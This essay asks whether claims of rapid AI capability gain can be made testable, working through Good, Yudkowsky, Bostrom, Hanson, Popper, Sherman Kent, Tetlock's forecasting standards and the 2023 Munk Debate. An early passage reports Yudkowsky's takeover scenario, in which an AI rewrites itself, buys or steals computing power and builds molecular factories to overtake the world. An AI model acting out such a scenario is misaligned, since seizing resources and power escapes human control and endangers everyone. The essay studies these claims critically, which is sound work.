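# Can the theory of rapid AI capability gain be made falsifiable? Probabilities, deadlines and Tetlock's forecasting standards

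## What is rapid capability gain, and what would make a claim about it testable?

Rapid capability gain is the claim that AI ability will at some point rise from roughly human level to far beyond it within a short time, which some authors take to mean days and others a few years. Writers call this period the takeoff, and describe it as fast or hard if it is brief and slow or soft if it is long. Most versions of the theory rely on a feedback loop in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to improve AI systems, the improved systems do better research, and the loop speeds up.

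### The theory and its main rival

The argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines, and there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

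Good's "unquestionably" doesn't follow from his definition, which guarantees that the machine is better than people at designing machines, but not that each round of improvement is as large as the last. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third is 5% better than the second, and the gain keeps halving. The machines would keep improving forever, but none would ever be more than about 21% better than the first. The philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that a given increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems one can design.

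*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is mainly about whether something like that premise holds. Yudkowsky uses the example of the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, whose behavior depended on k, the average number of neutrons that each neutron gave rise to. At k = 1.0006 the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because some of the neutrons came from delayed decays; with the same k for the immediate neutrons alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky says he is not arguing by analogy, but he uses k as a label for the returns on reinvested intelligence. Self-improvement fizzles out if k is below one, leads to steady growth of the familiar economic kind if k is slightly above one, and leads to an intelligence explosion if k is well above one on short timescales.

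Yudkowsky defends the idea of an intelligence explosion. In his scenario, a single AI system rewrites its own software, or buys or steals more computing power, until it is clever enough to design proteins, order the DNA for them by post and build molecular factories. A small project thereby overtakes the rest of the world. A 2008 passage quoted in Luuk's *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) gives the timescale as "weeks or less".

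Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, sorted takeoffs by length in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, gives the classes: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, a fast one minutes to days. Bostrom's model is a single equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At some point, which Bostrom calls crossover, most of the effort comes from the system itself, so optimization power grows with intelligence. If the two are proportional from then on, constant recalcitrance makes intelligence grow exponentially. If recalcitrance instead rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is linear and there is no explosion. If it falls in inverse proportion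 to intelligence, the equation reaches infinity in a finite time. No physical system could do that, but the result represents a very abrupt rise. We therefore can't predict the speed of growth from the equation without specifying how recalcitrance changes. Bostrom judged a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not exclude a slow one.

The guide's main doubt is about how a project would reach crossover. For example, if Google's staff spend about 0.5% of their hours on searches, a search engine that is 10% faster saves them 0.05% of their time, and the next improvement arrives sooner by about that much. This feedback is too weak to produce runaway improvement.

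The economist Robin Hanson made a broader version of this objection in a written debate with Yudkowsky in 2008. Tools have always helped people to improve other tools, sometimes in tight loops, but Hanson thinks these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. He still expects growth to accelerate greatly. By his figures, which Hutter cites in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming and every 900 years after it, and now doubles every fifteen; superhuman machines might shorten that to a month or even a week. Monthly doubling would multiply output about four thousand times in a year, so even this "gradual" growth would be very fast. Hanson and Yudkowsky differ mostly on where the growth happens. As Yudkowsky summarizes Hanson's view, noting that Hanson has not confirmed the summary, the gains come from the whole world economy and no single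 project gets far ahead of the others.

Authors also define the labels differently. LessWrong's *AI takeoff* counts anything from minutes to months as a hard takeoff, so a ten-week rise is hard by that definition but moderate by Bostrom's. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth instead of intelligence, calling a takeoff slow if the economy doubles over some four-year interval before it doubles over any one-year interval.

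### Four claims that need different evidence

In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. His prediction, which Hutter uses as a motto, combines a date, a transformation and what sounds like a catastrophe. Debates about rapid capability gain often fail to separate at least four claims: that it can happen, that it will happen if AI reaches some level, that it will happen by some date, and that it will end in disaster.

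The weakest claim, and the easiest to believe, is that rapid capability gain is possible. The relevant evidence comes from physics, computer science and biology, and it counts against the claim only if it reveals a barrier. Hutter repeats Chalmers's list of possible barriers: intelligence may have a ceiling, returns may diminish, or designers may get stuck at a local maximum, a design that no small change improves. Physics probably rules out infinite intelligence, but today's computers are so far from the physical limits that intelligence could still rise enormously.

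To say that the gain *will* follow once AI reaches a certain level, one needs evidence about how much improvement a given amount of research effort produces, and whether further improvement takes more effort as the systems get better. Yudkowsky draws his evidence from human evolution. Going from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as going from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that returns did not fall sharply as brains improved. The opposing evidence is that many computing tasks need exponentially more work for each equal step in performance. Neither observation is about AI systems improving AI systems. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues from the research organization RAND, recommends a more direct measure, which is how much AI is already speeding up AI research.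 People could also refuse to build or run such systems even if the technology allowed it. Hutter thought this unwillingness was the most likely thing to prevent a takeoff, though not very likely.

Yudkowsky imagines engineers who take eighty years to build an AI equal to *Homo erectus* and another ninety to reach *Homo sapiens*. He says this could be true but would astonish him, and adds that "one must distinguish possibility from probability". The same distinction applies to the intelligence explosion, since showing that it could happen doesn't show that it probably will.

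Predicting a date requires another kind of evidence, about trends in computing power, money and research, and about how far there is still to go. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. The website Boys Who Cried AI, in its entry *I. J. Good*, correctly marks this forecast as closed and incorrect. The failed forecast does not test his argument about the explosion, though, since no ultraintelligent machine arrived to set one off. A forecaster could also be right about when human-level AI arrives and wrong about what comes next. Yudkowsky puts the date of an intelligence explosion among the things we would like to know but probably can't.

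Evidence about how fast AI gains capability does not settle whether the result would be harmful. I. J. Good, the founder of the theory, thought human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early, according to organism.earth's collection of his quotes. His famous passage about the last invention that people need ever make ends with a condition that many quotations omit. In the excerpt on Bookmate, the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yudkowsky likewise holds that a hard takeoff is not necessarily bad, and that the result depends on the AI's goals.

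According to Luuk, a fast catastrophe would require more than high intelligence. The system would also have to possess or quickly gain the necessary knowledge, quickly turn it into control over the world, and then misuse that control. Luuk thinks physical experiments are the bottleneck. In his simulations, even an agent that always picked the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were physical, compared with 9.4 when they were digital. Much of that gap comes from the model's assumption that each physical test takes a hundred times as long, however intelligent the agent is. The two sides disagree about whether a superintelligence could need fewer or quicker experiments.

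Probability theory has a notation for keeping these claims apart. An unconditional probability is the chance that an event happens by a given date, with no "if" attached. A conditional probability is the chance of an event supposing that some other event happens first, written P(B | A), "the probability of B given A". For a catastrophe that arrives by way of rapid capability gain, all by the same date:

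P(level, gain and catastrophe) = P(level) × P(gain | level) × P(catastrophe | level and gain)

To use invented numbers, someone might give a 60% chance that AI reaches the crucial level by 2040, a 30% chance of rapid gain by then if it does, and a 20% chance of catastrophe by then if both happen. Multiplying these gives an 18% chance of rapid gain by 2040 and a 3.6% chance that catastrophe follows by then. A critic who takes "30%" as the overall chance of rapid gain by 2040 overstates the forecast by a factor of nearly two, and one who takes it as the chance of catastrophe overstates it by a factor of more than eight.

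### What a theory has to forbid

The complaint that such claims "cannot be wrong" draws on the philosopher Karl Popper, who wanted to know what separates science from other kinds of statement. His *Science as Falsification* (1963) gives the example of one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who gives his life to save the child. A follower of Freud could explain the first by repression and the second by sublimation. Popper concluded that the successes of Freud's theory were worth little because no behaviour could have conflicted with it. Einstein's theory of gravity, by contrast, implied that stars near the sun would appear slightly out of place during an eclipse. If astronomers had found no shift in 1919, they would have refuted the theory.

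Popper concluded from this that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning it must rule out some possible observation, and that the more it rules out, the better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that a single genuine counterexample refutes a universal law. For example, one working machine would refute the claim "There is no perpetual motion machine."

By contrast, observation can prove a statement that something exists but can't disprove it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* uses "unicorns exist": failing to find one here does not show that there are none elsewhere. Pelle's forum thread *Karl Popper* (2019) reproduces an example from Popper, the claim that some sequence of Latin couplets makes the Devil appear if someone pronounces it in the right way at the right time and place. However many verses failed, there would always be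 another to try.

"Rapid capability gain can happen at some time" has the same form. A year without a takeoff does not contradict it, and neither does a century. Nor does it help to sound more confident. Fisher and Severini, in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), distinguish writers such as Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who treat a technological transformation of humanity as inevitable, from those like Bostrom who call it likely if certain conditions hold. "Inevitable" is a much stronger word than "possible", but without a date it is just as safe from refutation, since the event can always be still to come. (Kurzweil does give a date, the mid-2040s, and that is the part of his view that the calendar can test.)

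The conditional claim is more testable. "Within weeks of becoming able to improve itself, an AI will be superintelligent" would be false if an AI spent a year improving itself without becoming superintelligent. But the claim can be tested only after an AI becomes able to improve itself and people agree that it has.

The bare claim that rapid capability gain is possible could still be true and meaningful. Popper insisted that untestable ideas can matter and can later become testable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Copernicus's sun-centred system, which could not be tested at first but which later astronomers found ways to test. An existence claim also gains content when a theory adds detail. Chemists looked for element 72, hafnium, without success until Niels Bohr's theory of the atom predicted several of its properties.

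### The four parts of a testable forecast

"It might rain" is a possibility claim, so a dry day does not count against it. You could turn this into a forecast by writing: "There is a 70% chance that the gauge at the city's airport will collect at least 0.2 millimetres of rain before midnight tomorrow, according to the weather service's published reading." This has an event (rain at a named place), a probability (70%) and a deadline (midnight tomorrow). It also has resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance that a third party uses to decide whether the event happened. Here, the criteria are the 0.2 millimetre threshold and the published reading, which prevent a later dispute over whether drizzle counts as rain.

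The older predictions about AI have some of these parts and lack others.

| Prediction | Event | Probability | Deadline | Resolution criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rain tomorrow | 0.2 mm or more at the airport | 70% | midnight tomorrow | the published gauge reading |
| Good, 1965 | someone builds an ultraintelligent machine | above 50% | end of the twentieth century | none beyond the definition |
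| Vinge, 1993 | people have the means to create superhuman intelligence | none | 2023 | none |
| "An intelligence explosion can happen" | an intelligence explosion | none | none | none |

Good's forecast is surprisingly testable. It doesn't name anyone to judge it, but its definition is so demanding that in 2000 it was clear no machine had met it. Vinge's is harder to judge because "the means" could require a finished machine, or only the chips and a method that would eventually work. His sentence doesn't specify which, so a defender and a critic could each pick the reading that suits them.

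Popper wanted such rules in science too, and asks in a footnote that "criteria of refutation" be laid down beforehand, so that everyone agrees which observations would count against the theory. Somebody must still decide whether the observation occurred. Popper compared this decision to a jury's verdict, in a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses. The jury follows rules known in advance, but it can be mistaken, and a later court can overturn its verdict.

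The wording of the event can matter more than anything else in an AI forecast. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers about two similar-sounding milestones. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could take over every occupation, whether or not businesses used them. Different framings of the same milestone moved the answers by ten to fifteen years. Both questions ask when AI will reach a level, so a referee couldn't use either answer to judge whether the rise beyond that level had been rapid.

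## What is wrong with saying "there is a possibility"?

The claim "there is a possibility of rapid capability gain" has no deadline and gives no probability. It rules out only a probability of zero, so someone who puts the chance at one in a billion and someone who puts it at 99% can both sincerely say it. People need at least a rough number to decide what to do, so each listener assumes one, usually without noticing that other listeners have assumed different ones.

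### The same words, different odds

Philip Tetlock is a psychologist who measures how well people predict political events. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues write that "might happen" can mean a probability anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on context.

Intelligence analysts ran into this problem much earlier. Sherman Kent's essay *Words of Estimative Probability* describes a March 1951 estimate of whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia. Kent sat on the board that approved the US government's National Estimates, and the board wrote that an attack that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was shocked, because he and his staff had taken the phrase to mean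 much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members, who had all agreed to the wording. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20. The phrase alone hid this disagreement, since the estimate had a deadline and a fairly clear event.

David Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey of 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers, who gave the chances out of 100 that they attached to 41 expressions. Wark counted a consensus if at least 70% of the answers fell within ten points of the most common one. "Almost certainly" met this standard, with 99% of analysts' answers in that range. "Possibly", "might" and "could" all failed, as did "serious possibility", for which the answers ran from about 25 to 95. The most common answer for "possibly" was 50, but this overstates the agreement because Wark recorded each range as its midpoint, so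 an answer of 10 to 90 counted as 50.

People also interpret vague deadlines differently. Of Wark's respondents, 19% took "next few years" to mean two to three years, 30% two to four, and 34% two to five. Adding "in the next few years" to a possibility claim therefore helps less than it seems to.

### "It almost happened" and "it will still happen"

Tetlock and colleagues describe two defences that forecasters use when an expected event doesn't happen, which are that it almost happened and that it will happen eventually. Suppose a writer warns in 2026 that AI might soon go far beyond human ability, and by 2035 it hasn't. The writer can say that only a new law or a shortage of chips prevented it, or that the argument was right and the timing was slightly off.

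A failed forecast may really have been almost right, or only early. A law, for example, might have stopped a takeoff that was about to begin. But the writer picks one of these defences after seeing the outcome, and would have had one for any outcome. A deadline removes the defence of being early, because a forecast for the end of 2030 has failed on 1 January 2031 even if the event happens that March. Resolution criteria remove the defence of being almost right, because they set a threshold that the outcome either meets or doesn't.

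Tetlock and colleagues also point out that many predictions begin with "all else equal", a condition that is never met outside a laboratory. "If progress continues at its present pace" can likewise make an AI forecast untestable unless the forecaster defines the pace.

A writer who only said "might" may not need any of these defences, since they can claim to have given warning if the takeoff comes and deny having predicted it if it doesn't. Kent thought analysts liked phrases such as "serious possibility" because they seem to convey a definite meaning while sparing the author responsibility for it. Tetlock's remedy is the forecasting tournament, in which people with opposing views give probabilities on the same questions and are scored on them.

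### What vague words cost

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%. Their written report to President Kennedy called this "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) recounts this story and then examines how much accuracy such wording loses in general.

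The researchers used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made on 380 questions between 2011 and 2015, in Tetlock's Good Judgment Project. The questions covered topics such as elections, growth rates and nuclear tests. All the volunteers had given numbers, so the researchers converted these to the equivalent of words by dividing the scale from 0 to 100% into equal categories and moving each forecast to the middle of its category. A division into two categories represents phrases like "we judge", which imply only that something is more likely than not. Three categories represent low, moderate and high confidence, and seven represent a series of phrases running from "remote" to "almost certain".

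They then compared Brier scores before and after. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better.

| Group | Average Brier score with original numbers | Average worsening, seven categories | Three categories | Two categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
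| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters, whom the project picked each year as its top 2%, lost by far the most accuracy. A 98% forecast for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.0004. With two categories, the forecast becomes 75% and the score rises to 0.0625, about 156 times as much. A poor forecaster's 98% is less reliable, so rounding it does less damage. The 562% figure is so large partly because the change is measured against a very small starting error. The median loss for superforecasters was 142%.

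Ordinary forecasters lost little accuracy with seven categories, so seven well-defined phrases are a reasonable substitute for numbers, at least for them. "Possible" is much coarser because it is a single category covering nearly the whole scale. Friedman and colleagues did not test that case, but their method would turn every forecast into 50%, giving a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happened. That is worse than the 0.189 scored by untrained people working alone.

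The volunteers made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the questions closed. Friedman and colleagues found similar results for the shorter and longer forecasts in their data, but none of those looked decades ahead, so the study doesn't show whether 12% is more informative than "unlikely" for an AI event in 2045. Many estimates of AI catastrophe also lie near the ends of the probability scale, where the results depended on who made the forecasts. When the researchers rounded ordinary forecasters' most extreme probabilities (below about 15% or above about 85%) into seven categories, the median score improved very slightly, but the same rounding made superforecasters' scores much worse. Very low probabilities seem to be informative when they come from people with a good forecasting record, but it's less clear that they are otherwise.

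### The Munk Debate motion

Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* records a debate in Toronto on 22 June 2023 on the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Max Tegmark of MIT and Yoshua Bengio of the Montreal institute Mila argued for the motion, and Yann LeCun of Meta and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute argued against it.

The event in the motion is reasonably clear. In interviews before the debate, the moderator, Rudyard Griffiths (2023), explained "existential" as the end of human civilisation, or a setback from which it could never recover. But "poses a threat" includes no probability or date. One supporter might give a 50% chance that a self-improving system destroys humanity by 2035, and another a 0.1% chance that terrorists do it with AI within the next 500 years. Both would vote for the motion, though they disagree about how likely this is, when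 it would happen and how.

The real speakers differed in similar ways. Tegmark described three routes to disaster: an AI with the wrong goal, a person who uses AI to kill, and a process in which companies and armies that hand their decisions to AI outcompete those that don't. The third does not require rapid capability gain. Bengio put most weight on the risk that people will misuse powerful systems, through malice or misunderstanding.

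LeCun's expectations did not clearly require him to oppose the motion. He called present-day chatbots "intrinsically unsafe" and said they would remain so if larger versions reached human level, which he doubted. He expected engineers to abandon them and build something safer, much as they had made jet engines safe. He therefore saw almost no threat in the sense of danger that remains after everyone has taken precautions. But "threat" can also mean the danger that makes the precautions necessary, and on that reading someone who shared all his expectations could have voted yes.

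The few numbers given in the debate also caused confusion. Karl von Wendt (2023), who declared his support for the motion, summarised each speaker's position in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. He put Tegmark's probability of an existential catastrophe above 10%, and reported that LeCun compared it to the risk of being wiped out by an asteroid. For Bengio he first wrote 10 to 50%, mistaking a forecast of capability for a forecast of catastrophe even though he had followed the debate closely. Bengio corrected him in the comments, explaining that the figure was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

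Before the debate 67% of the audience supported the motion, and afterwards 64% did. Munk Debates (2023) said only 3 percent of the audience had changed their opinions, but a net change of three points could hide many switches in both directions. The hall's voting system had also failed, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. More importantly, a yes-or-no vote on this motion can't register most changes of mind. For example, a listener whose estimate fell from 60% to 5% could have voted yes both times.

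Some claims in the interviews did include dates. Tegmark said that many people expected superhuman intelligence in two years, or perhaps the next year, but he was reporting their expectations, so a late arrival would not make his statement false. LeCun came closer to a forecast. He bet that within five years better systems would replace autoregressive language models, which produce text one piece at a time by predicting what comes next, and that these models would "disappear". The deadline is June 2028. He gave no probability, and people could argue about whether "disappear" means from research or from everyday products, but we can at least check the bet.

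Governments still talk as the motion did. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the world could be nearing a moment when "the development of AI could involve little or no human at all". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes this as a tipping point beyond which AI improves itself without human direction. Most theories of rapid capability gain rely on this feedback loop.

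There are two "coulds" here, one about whether the moment is near and one about what would happen then. If each means a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%, multiplying them gives anywhere from 1% to 81%. In a statement in the same announcement, Burnham drops the first "could" and says the world "is approaching" the tipping point. Neither version gives a date, so neither would be proved false if AI research still needed people in 2040. Burnham's speech was meant to win support for an international agreement, so it didn't have to be a forecast. But governments that are asked to sign would probably act differently if they thought the tipping point was two years away rather than twenty.

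### "No evidence" and "very unlikely"

Sceptics often speak this way too. Asked whether people might gradually hand all their decisions to AI, Mitchell told Griffiths that she didn't believe it would happen in "any near future" and added, "I just don't see any evidence for that". LeCun said that AI systems would not take over the world, "at least not anytime soon".

"I see no evidence" describes what the speaker knew at the time. If the event happened in 2035, Mitchell could still say that there had been no evidence in 2023, and she might be right. Britain's AI Security Institute made the opposite kind of statement when it said, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), that there was no reliable proof that current safety methods would work on more powerful systems. Both statements could be true whether the chance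 of disaster is 1% or 40%.

"Unlikely" is better, because people roughly agree on what it means. In Wark's survey the most common answer was 20%, and 80% of analysts were within ten percentage points of it. But 20% may be much higher than a sceptic intends. In the seven-category scale that Friedman and colleagues took from US intelligence guidelines, even "very unlikely" covers 15 to 28%. A sceptic who used the phrase that way would be giving a probability above the 10% at which, according to von Wendt, Tegmark starts to worry.

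LeCun's asteroid is at the other extreme. According to von Wendt, Tegmark put that risk at one in a hundred million. That is 15 million times smaller than 15%, yet many people would call both "very unlikely". Even the asteroid figure is incomplete, since von Wendt doesn't say whether it is the chance per year, per century or ever.

Kent also saw the opposite danger. He wrote that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but that a reader who is told it is "improbable" may stop paying attention.

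### What possibility claims are good for

Showing that something is possible is enough to refute a claim that it is impossible. LeCun dismissed as science fiction the idea that a machine could far surpass human intelligence the instant someone switched it on. A critic could refute the claim that this can't happen by describing a mechanism that breaks no known law of nature, without estimating a probability.

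The orthogonality thesis, which von Wendt raises in discussing the debate, is also a claim about what is possible. It holds that an AI could combine high intelligence with almost any goal. If it is true, intelligence alone does not guarantee that an AI will want what people want. But one commenter on von Wendt's article, who accepts the thesis, argues that it is very little evidence of danger, because it doesn't establish how likely an AI with different goals is or how hard it would be to avoid building one.

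Kent defended another use of "possible", for when analysts must report on something important but have almost no evidence about it. He contrasted this with a racetrack, where it is possible for any horse to win, even one with three legs, but we can quote odds. When analysts can't, he thought they should write "possible", with no "serious" or "distinct" in front of it, to tell the reader to make contingency plans. This is an honest way to admit ignorance, but, as Kent recognised, it works only if analysts use the word sparingly. They still have to choose which of the countless possible events to mention, and it is hard to see how they could do that without some rough idea of the odds.

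The precautionary argument relies more heavily on possibility. It holds that nobody needs a precise forecast, because the harm would be so great. Bengio told Griffiths that the missing ingredients of human-level AI might be a few years away, or decades, "but can we take a chance?" He said he would worry even if the danger were twenty years off, because preparation takes a long time.

The argument does justify some things. If a possible disaster is large enough and a study of it is cheap, the study is probably worthwhile, not least because it might reveal how likely the disaster is. Expensive measures are another matter. Suppose a safety programme would halve the chance of a catastrophe that kills eight billion people, and that its cost is as bad as losing 1,000 lives. If p is the probability of the catastrophe without the programme, then on a simple count of expected lives it is worth having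 when

p × 0.5 × 8 billion > 1,000

which means when p is greater than one in four million. Tegmark's 10% is 400,000 times above that threshold, and the asteroid figure of one in a hundred million is 25 times below it. Both are greater than zero, so "it is possible" can't tell us whether to pay for the programme. Friedman and colleagues make the general point that nobody can logically support a high-stakes decision without believing that its chance of success is large enough to justify the cost.

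One way to avoid probabilities is to compare only the worst outcomes and choose the action whose worst outcome is least bad. But stopping AI could also end terribly, since a pandemic that advanced AI would have prevented might kill everyone. Some of von Wendt's commenters expect AI to help with other threats of this kind. If both actions could lead to extinction, the rule doesn't favor either. Treating extinction as infinitely bad doesn't help, because both actions then have an infinite expected loss, however small their chances of causing extinction.

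A defender of precaution therefore needs a lower bound on the probability, though a rough one is often enough. In the example, "at least one in a thousand" would settle the matter as well as an exact figure. Von Wendt seems to accept this. He writes in the comments that there would be no reason to worry if the risk were as small as the asteroid figure, but that in his opinion it is "certainly above 1%". His case for taking the danger seriously depends on that estimate, but he gives no deadline for it.

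## What standards did Philip Tetlock propose?

Tetlock's interest in scoring predictions began with an argument about the Soviet Union. In 1984, the old Soviet leaders were dying one after another, and Americans disagreed bitterly about where President Reagan's hard line would lead. In EA Global's 2019 *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, he recalls that liberals feared a return to Stalinism or even a nuclear war, while conservatives thought the United States could contain the Soviet system but that the system would never change.

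Then Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and began reforms that ended with the breakup of the Soviet Union. Neither camp had expected this, yet both could soon explain it. Conservatives said Reagan had forced the Soviets to change, and liberals said the crumbling Soviet economy would have led to change anyway. Each explanation depends on what would have happened under a different president, which nobody can check. Tetlock therefore decided to collect experts' predictions before events happened.

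### Two rounds of keeping score

In the first study, which took about two decades, Tetlock gathered some 29,000 predictions from 284 experts on subjects such as the stability of multi-ethnic states and the risk of war. He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. The experts were overconfident. Events they called 85% likely happened roughly 65 to 70% of the time. They also struggled to beat simple rules, such as assuming that the latest trend would continue. "Foxes", who drew on many ideas, did better than "hedgehogs", who explained most things with a single idea.

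Tetlock and colleagues think people often go too far by citing the study as proof that experts do no better than chance. They argue that the study gave the experts little reason to do well. Tetlock had promised them anonymity to persuade them to take part, so there were no public winners or losers.

The second round was a contest that began in 2011. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, had five research programmes compete to produce the most accurate probabilities. Tetlock and colleagues report the results on more than 200 questions, on topics such as oil prices and clashes in the East China Sea. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Its best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts. It beat the other teams by 40% and the simple average of a control group of untrained people working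 alone by 60%.

That method started with an average that gave extra weight to recent forecasts and to forecasters with good records. It then pushed the average away from 50%. If five advisers each say 70% and each relies on different evidence, together they have better grounds for confidence than any one of them has alone. *How Much Better Can We Get When We Get Serious About Keeping Score?* (Tetlock, 2016) gives the rule, which is to multiply the logarithm of the odds by a constant. A constant of two squares the odds, so 7 to 3 becomes 49 to 9, or about 84%. The more the forecasters differ in outlook, the larger the constant should be. Tetlock admits that the method did "occasionally crash and burn".

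The 86.2% is less impressive when compared with a simple baseline. Tetlock (2015) said in *Edge Master Class 2015* that about 70% of questions in the latest year had come out in favour of the status quo, so someone who always predicted no change would have been right about 70% of the time. Forecasts of 51% and 99% also count equally towards the figure. The 60% improvement is more informative, because it takes into account the size of the errors and because the project randomly assigned people to the control group.

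But the control group consisted of volunteers, not intelligence analysts. Tetlock mentions only one comparison with professionals, and it is secondhand. The journalist David Ignatius, relying on classified sources, reported that the project had beaten a prediction market of analysts with access to secret information, by a margin that Tetlock put at 25 or 30%.

### Seven standards for a policy debate

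Tetlock thought the same rules could improve public arguments. He and his colleagues made the case in the 2014 paper and again in *Bringing probability judgments into policy debates via forecasting tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic, 2017), published in *Science*. Tetlock and Scoblic's newspaper article *The Power of Precise Predictions* applied the idea to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Across these works and his talks, Tetlock asks seven things of people who disagree about the future.

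1. Give the probability as a number. A common objection is that wars and elections are unique, so they have no frequency to estimate; Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) trace this doubt back to John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes. Tetlock answers it in 80,000 Hours' *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything*, an interview from 2019. He suggests putting hundreds of these supposedly unique events into one set and checking the forecasts for the whole set. When his team did this, the best forecasters turned out to be fairly well calibrated, meaning that events they gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time.

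2. Set a deadline. Former vice president Dick Cheney predicted that the Iran deal "will lead to a nuclear-armed Iran", but he gave no date. Besides removing the defence that the event will still happen, a deadline gives forecasters a reason to revise when nothing happens. If a dictator has one month left in which to fall, the chance that he falls in time is usually lower than it was a year earlier.

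3. Word the question so that a third party can settle it. Forecasters call this the clairvoyance test: someone who could see the future should be able to answer without asking what you meant. "Will the deal make America safer?" fails. Tetlock and Scoblic suggest asking whether Iran will export or dilute its low-enriched uranium in excess of 300 kilograms by the day the deal takes effect.

4. Ask many questions. Tetlock found that some outcomes turned on a few minutes or a tiny movement in interest rates, so one success or failure says little about the forecaster. Over hundreds of questions, luck matters much less.

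5. Publish the scores. This is what the 2005 study lacked. The scoring rule also has to reward honesty, so that someone who believes 70% can't expect to do better by announcing 90%. The Brier score has this property.

6. Change your mind in small steps, and keep a record. In the tournament, frequent small revisions were about three times as good as intelligence at predicting who would become a superforecaster. Tetlock told 80,000 Hours that this comparison is a little unfair to intelligence, since nearly everyone who took part was clever.

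7. Have both camps bet their reputations before the evidence arrives. Each side says what it expects and how far it will shift if it turns out to be wrong.

A lone writer can follow the first four rules today and at least keep a record of revisions. The bets require a willing opponent, and the contest needs someone to run it and keep score.

### Bets between opposing camps

Tetlock compares such bets to adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design a study together and state beforehand which results would change their minds. He credits the term to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who used the method with his critics.

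Tetlock and colleagues describe how it might work in a dispute about unconscious racial bias. Some expert witnesses had told courts that such bias is so pervasive that employers can't comply with equal-opportunity law unless managers have to meet numerical goals. Other psychologists doubted that laboratory measures of bias predict much about behaviour at work. Tetlock and a colleague proposed testing how much of the bias remains when people have to answer for their decisions in different ways. Each camp would bet on the size of the effect before any data came in.

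In his 2015 class, Tetlock described a tournament version. Two camps of economists, one favouring government stimulus and the other austerity, would each write ten or twenty questions that they thought they could answer better than their rivals. Both camps would then answer all the questions, so neither could limit the contest to those that favoured it. A camp would win clearly if it did better on both sets. The losers could still refuse to change their minds, but Tetlock said they would "look somewhat foolish".

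Tetlock expects people who know they will be scored to become more moderate even before any results arrive. Outside a tournament, bold claims are often rewarded. In the same class, the political scientist Robert Axelrod pointed out that an analyst who says 95% and is right has done fine, but one who says 100% and is right becomes "the go-to person". A scoring rule that rewards honesty removes this temptation. Knowing that a public result is coming also gives people a reason to look for the flaws in their own case first. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), Mellers, Tetlock and Arkes group tournaments with other exercises that make people humbler, such as probing how well they understand the causes and effects they talk about.

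Tetlock's standards appear to conflict with his own early research, which found that holding people accountable can make them evasive. The economist Tyler Cowen raised this in Conversations with Tyler's *Philip E. Tetlock on Forecasting and Foraging as a Fox* (2020). Tetlock replied that the effect depends on what people are accountable for. Forecasters in a tournament answer only for accuracy, whereas people in most organisations answer to superiors whose opinions they can guess, so they drift toward those opinions or avoid committing themselves.

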